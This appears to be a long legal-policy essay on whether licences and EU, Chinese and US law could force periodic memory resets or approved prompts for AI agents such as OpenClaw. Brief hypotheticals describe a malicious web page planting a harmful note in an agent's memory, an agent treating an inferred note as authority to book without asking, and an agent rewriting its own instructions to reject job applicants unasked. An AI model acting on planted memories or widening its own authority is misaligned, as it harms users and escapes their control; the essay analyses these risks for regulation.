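The Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software non-profit, thinks the court misread the licence. Its policy fellow Bradley Kühn, who helped write the AGPL, offered an expert report, which Davila excluded. *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink* (Kühn, 2022) mainly argues that section 10 already stops recipients from adding restrictions, so the right of removal in section 7 would have little effect if it did not apply to the original owner's additions. The drafters' notes from the time support this, since they mention program authors who claim to use the licence while banning commercial use.

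Kühn accepts that Neo4j could license its work however it wanted, but replies that the company chose a text that gives recipients this right. It could have written a new licence under another name, without the AGPL's preamble. Kühn's reading of section 7 seems more natural than Davila's, under which a user would have to find out who added a restriction before knowing whether to obey it.

Suhy appealed. In January 2025, the Software Freedom Conservancy announced a supporting brief and warned that the lower court's reading could spread to related licences with the same wording (*SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7*, 2025). The Free Software Foundation (2025), which publishes the AGPL, filed a brief in March to correct what it called misstatements by Neo4j about the foundation and the licence. The Ninth Circuit does not seem to have published a decision on this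 appeal yet.

The Free Software Foundation took the same position in a second dispute in 2026. The head of OnlyOffice, an office suite licensed under the AGPL, claimed that a fork called Euro-Office violated the licence. According to *FSF clarifies its stance on AGPLv3 additional terms*, the foundation answered that OnlyOffice had added incompatible restrictions, which recipients could remove. The IE-Forum opinion also treats the list in section 7 as closed.

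If Suhy wins, operators on the west coast of the United States could safely delete any reset clause that OpenClaw's foundation added to the AGPL. If Neo4j wins, the clause would probably stay, provided the foundation owned all the code. If outside contributors licensed their work to the foundation under the AGPL, the foundation would also be a recipient, and recipients may not add restrictions. A wholly new licence would avoid the argument over section 7, but a court would still have to decide whether the clause was a condition or a covenant.

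Operators may also be able to avoid the framework's licence by replacing the framework. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. GitHub*, in which programmers complained that the coding assistant Copilot reproduced their code without its copyright notices. The court held that Copilot had not removed any notices, because it had generated new code that never carried one. An operator who asks a coding agent to write a new framework might therefore face little risk under this part of the DMCA. As the National Law Review notes, the court did not decide whether AI-generated code infringes copyright. The ruling also does not protect someone who copies a file and strips out the notice, as Neo4j alleged Suhy did.

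### Do people follow the licences they have now?

The existing licences closest to a reset clause are behavioural-use licences, which let people use a model but prohibit certain purposes. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma have such terms, including bans on harassment. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined the listings of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found behavioural-use licences on 12.1% of models and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. These must be shares of the roughly 650,000 models that had any licence, since 61.5% of 1.7 million would exceed that number. About 79,000 models therefore had behavioural restrictions, or less than 5% of all 1.7 million.

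McDuff and colleagues also ran a website that generates such licences from a menu of clauses. People used it to create just over 300 licences in 14 months. Nearly half covered source code, so some developers evidently want to restrict how others use their programs as well as their models. But McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". A scanner can detect that a project contains restricted code without showing what the project does with it.

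Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured whether licence terms survive when developers build models into applications. They collected the details of 1.6 million models and then took the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes". They searched GitHub for Python files that named any of these models, and checked the structure of the code to make sure it actually loaded the model. This left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the application had a permissive licence that dropped the model's restrictions. Licences written specifically for machine learning, which often limit use, almost vanished:

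| Type of model licence | Share of links where the application kept that type |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licence | 0.4% |

The 35.5% is based on licence labels and doesn't count confirmed violations. A programmer can publish a small script under the MIT licence that downloads Llama without claiming to relicense Llama. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an application's own code may have a different licence, but machine-learning licences commonly require the application to include the model's terms as well. Labels also don't show whether anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. Carelessness probably explains much of the result, since the software Jewitt and colleagues built to suggest compatible licences could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts.

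The permissive-washing audit, by much of the same team, measured compliance with a far easier obligation. Permissive licences such as MIT let people do almost anything, provided they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. The team traced chains from a dataset to a model to an application in which all three had permissive labels, covering 4,077 models and 16,408 applications. The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications using models that had both, only 5.75% preserved the model's notice, though 74.2% of all the applications included a licence text and copyright notice of their own.

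A reset clause could easily fail to reach the operator. If the person who uploads a modified model leaves out the licence file, the next user may never see the clause, and a court would be reluctant to find that they had agreed to it. Copying the file takes a few seconds, yet many developers don't do it, so few private operators are likely to delete an agent's useful memory every month because a licence requires it. Large companies may be more careful, because their lawyers check licences before staff install anything.

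### Who would sue, and how would they find out?

To bring a copyright claim, the foundation would have to own the copyright in the code. Contributors to an open-source project often keep the copyright in what they write, and unless they have signed it over, the foundation could sue only over the portions it owns. A contract claim would avoid this problem, but the likely award would not cover even the initial legal fees.

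Model developers have more money, but they have passed up much stronger cases. Licences for the image generator Stable Diffusion almost universally prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, yet many people have used the model to make them. Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuit over this. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators who misused open models, but that was public enforcement. A developer that did not sue those users is unlikely to sue someone for not clearing harmless notes from an agent's memory.

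Non-profits sometimes enforce copyleft licences, but a single case takes a lot of effort. The Software Freedom Conservancy is asking on its website for about $250,000 to fund long-term staff for its work on 3D printers, including alleged AGPL violations by the manufacturer Bambu Lab. An investigator can buy a Bambu Lab printer and examine its software, but someone who runs an agent at home distributes nothing to examine.

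The foundation couldn't rely on the framework to report missed resets, since operators can edit its code. An employee or former partner might report the operator. An agent might also reveal a missed reset, for instance by mentioning in a public chat in October something it learned in April, but the operator could answer that the agent had just read it in an old email. McDuff and colleagues suggest model fingerprints and watermarked output as future aids, but these can identify only the model, not the age of the memory in its prompt.

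If the foundation had enough evidence to bring a case, it could ask the court for access to the operator's disk. It would more likely learn of the breach from someone else's lawsuit. For example, the agent might send out confidential files or empty an account, and the victim's lawyers might then find six months of notes in MEMORY.md.

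## What could the law require of companies?

Legislatures could restrict agents' memory and prompts at every company a statute covers, whereas OpenClaw's foundation can bind only those who accept its licence. A regulator could fine a company that broke the statute without proving that anyone lost money. So far, no jurisdiction appears to require businesses in general to reset their agents periodically or to choose prompts from an approved list.

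Several laws do affect what a company's agent may remember or how the company may instruct it. Many of them are new, and the EU has postponed some of its rules:

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | 5 November 2025 |
| California's law on companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act: enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
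| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: main requirements | 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

### Does saving a note count as learning?

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses a person's credit. A retailer's refund agent would probably not qualify. A better example is an agent, sold to recruitment agencies by a vendor, that ranks applicants and keeps notes on what it finds.

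In March the agent saves the line "People with gaps in their CV rarely stay long." It then ranks such applicants lower, the agency hires none of them, and no new evidence can contradict the note. Article 15 of the Act covers this kind of feedback loop. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, its vendor must design it to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later decisions. The Act lets the vendor choose how to do this, for example by scheduling a monthly reset, having a person review each saved line, or preventing the agent from saving opinions about applicants.

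It is less clear whether an agent "learns" when its weights are frozen. A vendor could argue that only a change to the weights counts, and that saving notes is ordinary data storage. *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that introduce the Act, supports a broader reading because it describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The recruitment agent seems to fit that description, since it ranks people differently after it saves the note. The broader reading also makes more sense because a rejected applicant loses the interview whether the bias is in the weights or in a text file. But recitals only guide interpretation, and no court seems to have decided the question.

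#### When a changed agent needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the vendor did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes from continued learning don't count if the vendor determined them in advance and covered them in the first assessment.

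The vendor of the recruitment agent could declare that the agent will save each recruiter's preferred interview times and report format. The agent could then save such notes for years without a new assessment. If the agent rewrote AGENTS.md and began rejecting applicants without asking anyone, that would probably be a substantial modification. If the recruitment agency made the same edit, it could take on the vendor's legal duties for the modified system.

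This is the closest EU law comes to an approved prompt set, but the vendor declares a range of behaviour and can use any wording that stays within it. A vendor might declare that its agent "adapts to the user's instructions", which would cover almost anything. For recruitment software, the vendor also carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report by the think tank CERRE, is about substantial modification, but regulators have had no chance to test such declarations because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

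The EU set the later dates in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also explains the grace period for existing products. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be exempt in 2030, with three years of notes in its memory. Filling the memory would probably not count as a design change, because the agent was designed to save notes.

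The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A company that deleted these logs when it reset its agent each month could therefore break the Act.

### What can the European Commission order?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the company to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

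These powers apply to the model, whereas an agent's memory is in the framework. The Commission might be able to require a model developer to train its model to decline certain standing instructions, but it could not use the same powers to make a retailer empty MEMORY.md. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A retailer therefore does not become a model developer by giving its agent long instructions or saving notes to its memory, because neither involves training.

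The Commission has more power over a company that develops both the model and the agent, as in arrangement A. Under the European Union's amendment, the Commission's AI Office is the sole supervisor of most such systems, with exceptions for courts, critical infrastructure and some regulated products. Its officials can enter business premises, copy data on any medium and question staff. If a rule required Google to delete its hosted agent's memories after 30 days, the AI Office could inspect the servers to check compliance. Because OpenClaw and Claude come from different companies, an agent that a retailer builds from them would normally remain under national authorities.

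The amendment also affects prompts in one narrow area. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. A company whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have reasonable safeguards, such as "safe prompt design" and "runtime prompt guardrails". The company might add a line to its system prompt, but it can choose the wording and may also need other safeguards, such as an output filter.

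### Liability for what an agent learns after sale

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software. When deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider, among other things, how its ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. According to one of the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes.

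For example, a family might buy a personal agent from a company that hosts and updates it. In January the agent reads a malicious web page and saves the note "Photos older than five years are safe to delete." In April it deletes the family's photo archive. The company might argue that the agent was safe when sold and that the dangerous note came later. The directive restricts this defence when the defect comes from software or a related service that the manufacturer still controls. The family could claim for the lost photos because the directive covers the destruction of data that isn't used for work.

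A manufacturer could reduce this risk by making memories expire or by labelling their origin, as OpenClaw does. The directive requires neither, but it makes harmful notes more expensive for the company that let its product save them. This incentive is weaker for agents used by businesses. Only individuals can claim compensation, and not for purely financial losses, so a retailer whose agent paid out undeserved refunds would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

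Resets could also make a lawsuit harder to defend. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A company that had deleted the January note and every log of it might be unable to show where the note came from, even if the family had typed it in themselves.

### China's policy on agents

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry published the Implementation Opinions on agents. The Opinions define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. However, the safety chapter sets no limit on memory, and the technology chapter calls for more research on long-term memory.

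Companies are to sort an agent's decisions into three levels: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. A travel-booking agent might compare hotels freely but need authorization to pay for one. The user keeps the right to know what the agent does on its own and has the final say. The Opinions don't explain how memory affects these levels. Suppose the agent has saved the note "No need to ask about bookings under 500 yuan." If the user wrote it, the note may count as authorization. If the agent inferred it from two quick approvals, a company that treated it as authorization would be letting the agent widen its own authority.

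Oversight of an agent also depends on where a company uses it. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and can require companies to file information about an agent, test it or recall it. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A regulator could ask for the system prompt in a filing, or treat a memory reset as a form of recall, but the Opinions mention neither.

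They also propose exploring a registration platform that would give agents digital identities and record their developers, deployment, protocols and certificates. Such a registry could help an investigator find the company behind an agent, but it would not show what the agent had saved since registration.

#### Are the Opinions binding?

On 8 May 2026, the Chinese government's website announced the Opinions as "guidelines" in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), though Zhao's *China's new AI rules* lists the agent rules among three regulatory developments that China introduced in July 2026. Also on 8 May, an official of the internet regulator described the Opinions as a way of carrying out the government's existing "AI+" plan, according to Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative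 Development* (2026). That plan aims for adoption of agents and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027, which may explain why the Opinions do so little to restrict memory.

The Opinions have therefore been government policy since 8 May, but they don't by themselves create legal duties that a company could be fined for breaking. The rules on human-like AI services came as a numbered government order, with penalties and a start date of 15 July. Zhao may have grouped the documents together because of that date. The Chinese lawyer Wang Xinrui, quoted in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, also calls the Opinions a supporting document, aimed at public bodies, state-owned companies and major platforms. He expects narrow legislation to follow. Large companies will probably pay attention to the Opinions anyway, because the bodies that wrote them also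 regulate those companies.

Legislation might focus on controls that work whatever an agent remembers, such as limits on its computing power, spending and permissions. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears about runaway agents overstated, because people can still impose these limits or shut an agent down.

#### Human-like AI services

The July rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are outside the rules if they don't involve such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, shows how the rules treat memory and long sessions:

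- Companies must give users options to copy and delete their chat history.
- They must remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must offer a mode for minors, with time limits among its settings.
- They may not offer minors virtual relatives or romantic partners.

The full text of China's rules for AI companions requires a reminder for anyone who uses the service continuously for two hours. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. Either way, the user can dismiss it and carry on, and the companion keeps its memories.

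An earlier draft went further and let guardians request the deletion of a minor's chat history. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* objected that a 16-year-old might have confided in a companion for years and have no other outlet, and that a parent could erase all of it with one email. The final rules omit this right. The objection could apply to any mandatory reset of a companion, since the shared history may be the part of the service the user values most.

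Fines are small, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service, which would deter a large company more. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment, and must reject or remove apps that break the rules. A government could require a reset function in hosted agents and have app stores check for it in the same way.

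### American rules on companions and children

The United States has no general federal law on AI agents. New York and California were among the first states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law defines an AI companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation. The operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The law does not limit what the companion retains. A service that forgot everything between sessions might fall outside the definition, so the law could give some companies a small reason to drop memory.

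California requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it doesn't cover most business agents. It also doesn't limit what a chatbot remembers about a child, but other states have been considering companion chatbot laws and could add such a limit.

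Federal privacy rules already restrict what agents can remember about younger children. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, an online service may keep personal information collected from a child under 13 only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. Amended rules, with a general compliance date in April 2026, explicitly forbid keeping it indefinitely. If a company knows that a nine-year-old is using its homework agent, the agent could remember which fractions to practise next, but the company would have to delete the child's personal details once it no longer needed them.

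The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces those rules, can also act against companies that break their own promises. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the pictures of users who deactivated their accounts but had kept them. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the face-recognition models it had developed with them. The FTC could bring a similar case against a company that advertised monthly memory resets and then skipped them, but not against one that had made no such promise.

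#### Could a state go further?

A state that required resets for agents in general might face a federal challenge. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposed federal law that would override state rules, except those on child safety.

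An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, and Congress does not seem to have passed a general pre-emption law since. Limits on children's chatbots are therefore legally safer than a reset rule for every business. Companies could also argue that one state's reset rule unfairly burdens interstate trade, because many run the same agent nationwide.

A system prompt is text that a company's staff wrote, so a law that prohibited them from using it until an official approved it could also look like a prior restraint on speech, which US courts rarely allow. A state could reply that it was regulating how a machine works, as governments do with medical devices. That argument would be stronger for an agent that adjusts insulin doses than for one that drafts marketing emails.

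### Offering a reset and carrying one out

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software, has the wording closest to a reset rule. Springlex's copy of the Act says a product must come with a secure default configuration, "including the possibility to reset the product to its original state". The Act also requires that users be able to "securely and easily remove on a permanent basis all data and settings", as reproduced in Danish Standards' *Cyber Resilience Act and the horizontal standards* (2025).

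For a commercial agent, the original state would presumably be the instruction and persona files as the manufacturer supplied them, with an empty memory. OpenClaw's `forget` command leaves many copies in place, so a company that sold an agent based on OpenClaw would need to add a more thorough function to remove all data permanently.

The requirements apply only "where applicable" and depend on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, according to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu. A manufacturer and a business customer can also agree on different default settings for a tailor-made product, and non-commercial open-source software gets separate treatment. Most importantly, the user decides whether to reset the agent, and if a customer never does, neither the customer nor the manufacturer breaks a rule.

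Other laws give someone else the decision, or tie deletion to the purpose of the data:

| Rule | What the company must do | When deletion happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Build in a reset and permanent deletion | When the user chooses |
| China's rules on human-like services | Offer deletion of chat history | When the user chooses |
| EU data protection law (GDPR): right to erasure | Delete personal data after a valid request | When the person asks |
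| GDPR: storage limitation | Delete or anonymize personal data it no longer needs | When the purpose ends |
| US children's privacy rules | Delete a child's personal data it no longer needs | When the purpose ends |
| A hypothetical monthly mandate | Delete the agent's memory | Every month |

The GDPR's storage limitation is the existing duty most similar to a mandatory reset, because a company has to comply even if nobody asks. Suppose the refund agent saves "Ms Novak can't carry parcels upstairs because of her back." The retailer may need this until her replacement sofa arrives, and must then delete it or remove what identifies her. If the sofa arrives in three days, a monthly reset would be too slow. The note that a courier's tracking page runs a day late contains no personal data, so the retailer can keep it for years.

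A duty to offer a reset is also much easier to enforce than a duty to reset every month. If a vendor sells the same agent to 5,000 businesses, an inspector can buy one copy and test its reset button with a marker sentence. If the button doesn't work, the vendor can fix it for everyone with an update. Monthly resets would mean 60,000 resets a year on the businesses' own systems, and a business could reverse any of its resets from a backup.

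Customers are also likely to complain if they press a reset button and find that the agent still knows their old address. They are less likely to report an agent that skips a compulsory reset, because they have lost nothing and may be pleased.

### What would a mandate have to define?

A legislature could still require resets for agents it considers dangerous enough. It would have to settle several details that a rule such as "delete the agent's memory every month" leaves open.

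#### Who is bound?

Running one agent may involve four companies. A retailer might use an agent that a vendor built with OpenClaw and that calls Anthropic's Claude through Amazon. Anthropic and Amazon can't delete files on the retailer's server, and the vendor may have no access after the sale. The law could require the vendor to supply a working reset and require whoever stores the memory to run it. The AI Act already divides duties between the company that supplies a system and the company that uses it.

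The law would also need a threshold, because a rule for every agent would cover even software that tidies meeting notes. The law could apply only to agents that can make payments, run code or contact people outside the company. The Chinese approach of sorting agents by sector and use is easier to administer, since a regulator already knows which companies are banks. However, it could miss a powerful agent used for ordinary office work.

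#### What counts as memory?

The definition is probably the hardest part to write. Here is how three possible definitions would treat the refund agent's records:

| Definition of memory | A line in MEMORY.md | A note the agent left on a ticket | A customer's original email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that the framework saves for the agent's later use | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anything the agent wrote and can read again | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
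| Anything the agent can read again | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The narrowest definition is the easiest to check, but a company could get around it by keeping the agent's notes in the ticket system. The second would close that gap, but it would also cover every invoice, letter and piece of code the agent had written, some of which the company must keep for tax or other reasons. Under the third, the retailer would have to delete its customers' emails every month.

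A workable law might start with the narrow definition and prohibit companies from storing notes elsewhere to avoid the reset. Regulators would then have to judge why someone put a note on a ticket. The law should let companies keep logs but forbid them to feed the logs back to the agent. It should also cover training, because a company that runs an open-weight model could move some of the memory into the weights by training the model on the old notes just before deleting them.

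The law would also have to let staff restore safety rules and useful facts after a reset. But staff who can enter any text can paste in the old MEMORY.md. A rule that allows only reviewed text would have to specify who reviews it and what they should reject.

#### How often?

A fixed interval between resets lets busy agents do far more than idle ones before each reset. With monthly resets, an agent that makes 1,000 model calls a day makes about 30,000 between resets, while one that makes ten a day makes about 300. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that conventional monitoring and enforcement might not work for agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Requiring a reset after a set number of actions would suit such agents better than a fixed interval, but companies would need a reliable way to count actions and a rule for agents that split their work among helpers.

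Regulators could instead order resets after an incident. If a malicious web page had planted an instruction in thousands of agents on 14 April, the order could require companies to restore each affected agent's memory to its state on 13 April, or to remove everything the agent saved from that page. Agents that never visited the page could keep their memories. Companies would have a reason to cooperate, since the instruction could harm them too. This seems more useful than resetting every agent monthly, but it works only after someone has noticed the problem.

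#### What about prompts?

Requiring approval for every prompt would overwhelm a regulator. If 10,000 companies each changed an agent's instructions twice a month, officials would have to review 240,000 changes a year. At 30 minutes each, that would take 120,000 hours, or about 70 people working full time. Officials would also have to understand each company's business well enough to know whether a new instruction was dangerous.

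A lighter rule could require companies to save every version of their instruction files, record who approved each change, and show the history to a regulator on request. This would cost little for companies that already use version control. It would not prevent a bad instruction from taking effect, but after an accident an investigator could find out when the instruction was added and who approved it. Officials could require advance approval only for a few uses where a single mistake might kill someone.

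#### What proof?

The simplest evidence would be a record of each reset, with the time, the state the company restored, and the name of the person responsible. A company could invent this record, so the law would need penalties for false statements. The European Union's amendment offers a model, since the AI Office can fine companies that supply incorrect or misleading information. Proving that a manager signed a false declaration may be easier than proving what was in an agent's memory on a particular night, especially if an employee is willing to testify.

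Inspectors could also make unannounced visits. They could compare the latest reset record with the agent's current files, check the backups, and ask the agent about something it should have forgotten. A correct answer would justify further questions but would not prove a breach. Technical proof from the machine itself could fill some of the gaps, if companies had the hardware and software to provide it.

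## Can legal duties reach people who run agents at home?

Reset records and unannounced inspections are suited to a business with premises, staff and accounts. Suppose a translator in Dublin runs OpenClaw on a laptop at home. The agent books her appointments and sorts the family's email, and it has kept notes about her relatives for a year. The main EU laws that affect companies' agents do not cover most of what she does. To impose resets or approved prompts on her, a legislature would have to write a new rule, and it would face objections about privacy and free speech that a retailer could seldom raise.

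### What the exemptions cover

The AI Act calls anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority a deployer. Article 2(10), in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts individuals from a deployer's obligations when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". The exemption applies even though an agent may affect other people, a possibility the European Commission's *Recital 13* acknowledges.

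The translator loses this exclusion for any work the agent does for her paying clients. Using the agent for a high-risk purpose doesn't remove the exclusion, at least on the wording of Article 2(10). For example, if the agent ranks applicants for a job as her children's nanny, it does the same task as recruitment software, but she could argue that the hiring is purely personal.

If she publishes her own version of the agent, she would need a separate exclusion for AI systems "released under free and open source licences". Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls this exclusion surprisingly limited. It does not cover high-risk systems, practices the Act prohibits, or systems subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt, and include making sure people know when they are dealing with an AI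 system. An agent that answers strangers' messages probably falls under Article 50. The developer would then have to make sure those strangers knew they were writing to a machine, but would not have to change the agent's memory.

Programmers who publish parts of an agent, such as a free memory add-on, get more protection. The European Commission's *Recital 89* would spare them the duties that the Act imposes along the supply chain, unless the part is a general-purpose model. They lose this protection if they charge for the add-on or otherwise make money from it, such as through paid support. According to *Recital 103*, they also lose it if they use people's personal data for anything other than improving the software's security or its compatibility with other programs.

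The GDPR matters more for memory, because the agent's notes about relatives are personal data. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *What is the household exemption?*, the GDPR does not apply to data an individual keeps solely for "personal, family or household affairs" or for recreation. The exemption ends if the person uses the data for business or makes it public.

The EU's highest court has read the exemption narrowly. It refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her fellow volunteers on a website, because anyone on the internet could read the page (Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*). It later held that data protection law applied to a man because his home security camera also filmed part of the street (Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*). By the same reasoning,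 the translator could lose the exemption if her agent posted its daily notes online or used a connected doorbell camera to record people walking past.

The Cyber Resilience Act puts its duties on those who supply products, so the translator owes nothing under it for merely running an agent. It covers open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and the European Commission says that software "not monetised" by its makers normally falls outside. Slides from a meeting of RIPE, a forum for network operators, list signs that a project is commercial, including charging for the product, charging more for support than it costs to provide, selling users' data, and seeking to profit from donations. If the translator sold her version for €5 a month, she would eventually have to give it the reset function that the Act requires. But the Act defines software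 as something that "consists of computer code", as the law firm BCLP quotes it, so someone who sold only persona files in plain English might not be covered.

| Exemption | Who benefits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: personal use | Individuals who use an agent privately | Professional use |
| AI Act: open-source systems | People who release a whole system | A high-risk or prohibited use; transparency duties under Article 50 |
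| AI Act: open-source components | People who release tools or add-ons | Charging for them or otherwise making money from them |
| GDPR: household use | Individuals who keep data for private purposes | Business use, publication, or recording public places |
| Cyber Resilience Act: non-commercial software | People who supply free software | Selling it or otherwise making money from it |

Without any of these exemptions, the translator would have to delete notes about her relatives once she no longer needed them, and her aunt could demand to see what the agent had written about her. The translator still would not have to reset her agent every month, because businesses have no such duty either.

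There is a case for narrowing the household exemption anyway. Legislators included it partly because they thought private data processing was unlikely to do much harm, but van de Sloot points out in *Home is where the heart is* that individuals now have far more powerful tools. An agent that can read ten years of email and act on it makes this concern more serious. However, legislators also wanted to protect privacy at home, and a year of an agent's notes may reveal more about a family than an address book did.

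### Inspecting a private machine

An inspector who looked only at the translator's workspace folder would learn little about her private life, but would miss any copy she kept elsewhere. To check properly, the inspector would have to search all her devices and accounts for text that might have come from the agent, and would see her medical appointments, her clients' documents and her messages to her sister.

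In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of homes and computers. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a housing inspector needed a warrant to enter a home without the occupant's consent. But it also allowed courts to issue warrants for routine inspections of a whole area without evidence against any particular household, so they could conceivably allow an inspection programme for home agents. *Riley v. California* (2014) would be a greater obstacle for the government. It generally requires police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, because a phone holds so much private information. In Europe, the state would have to show that the intrusion was proportionate, which would be difficult if the agent had done nothing wrong.

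Inspections on a realistic scale would not deter many people either. The Next Web estimates that there are 135,000 OpenClaw agents. If officials visited 1% of them each year, they would make 1,350 visits, and the average operator could expect one visit every 100 years.

### Approving a text before anyone uses it

A prior restraint requires people to get official permission before they speak or publish, instead of punishing them afterwards. US courts distrust such rules because officials can use them to suppress views they dislike, and because people who need permission start to censor themselves. A licensing system is more likely to survive if officials apply clear criteria and decide within a short fixed time, and if courts can quickly review their decisions. An approved prompt set could easily fail this test. To add a paragraph to AGENTS.md, the translator would have to send it to an agency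 and wait for approval.

Two cases about encryption suggest how judges might treat that requirement. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, in source code and later in English instructions. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and said he needed a licence to export the paper, the code or the instructions. Posting source code on the internet generally counted as exporting it.

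In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence on grounds as vague as "foreign policy interests". They could also delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and no court could review the result.

The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can directly control a computer. The majority answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech. A footnote put Bernstein's English instructions "nearer the heartland of the First Amendment" than his code. AGENTS.md is also a set of English instructions, but it is addressed to a model, while Bernstein wrote for other people.

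The decision is no longer binding. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the export rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing code without a licence, but said an electronic version might need one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that judges should consider what the code does when they assess a regulation. Under the test the court described, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will actually reduce them. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules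 passed.

A rule requiring an approved prompt set might not meet that standard. Planted instructions that persist in memory are a real problem, but the idea that harmful personas spread by selection is still mostly conjecture. The government would also have to explain how the rule would help if an operator could move a forbidden sentence from AGENTS.md to MEMORY.md.

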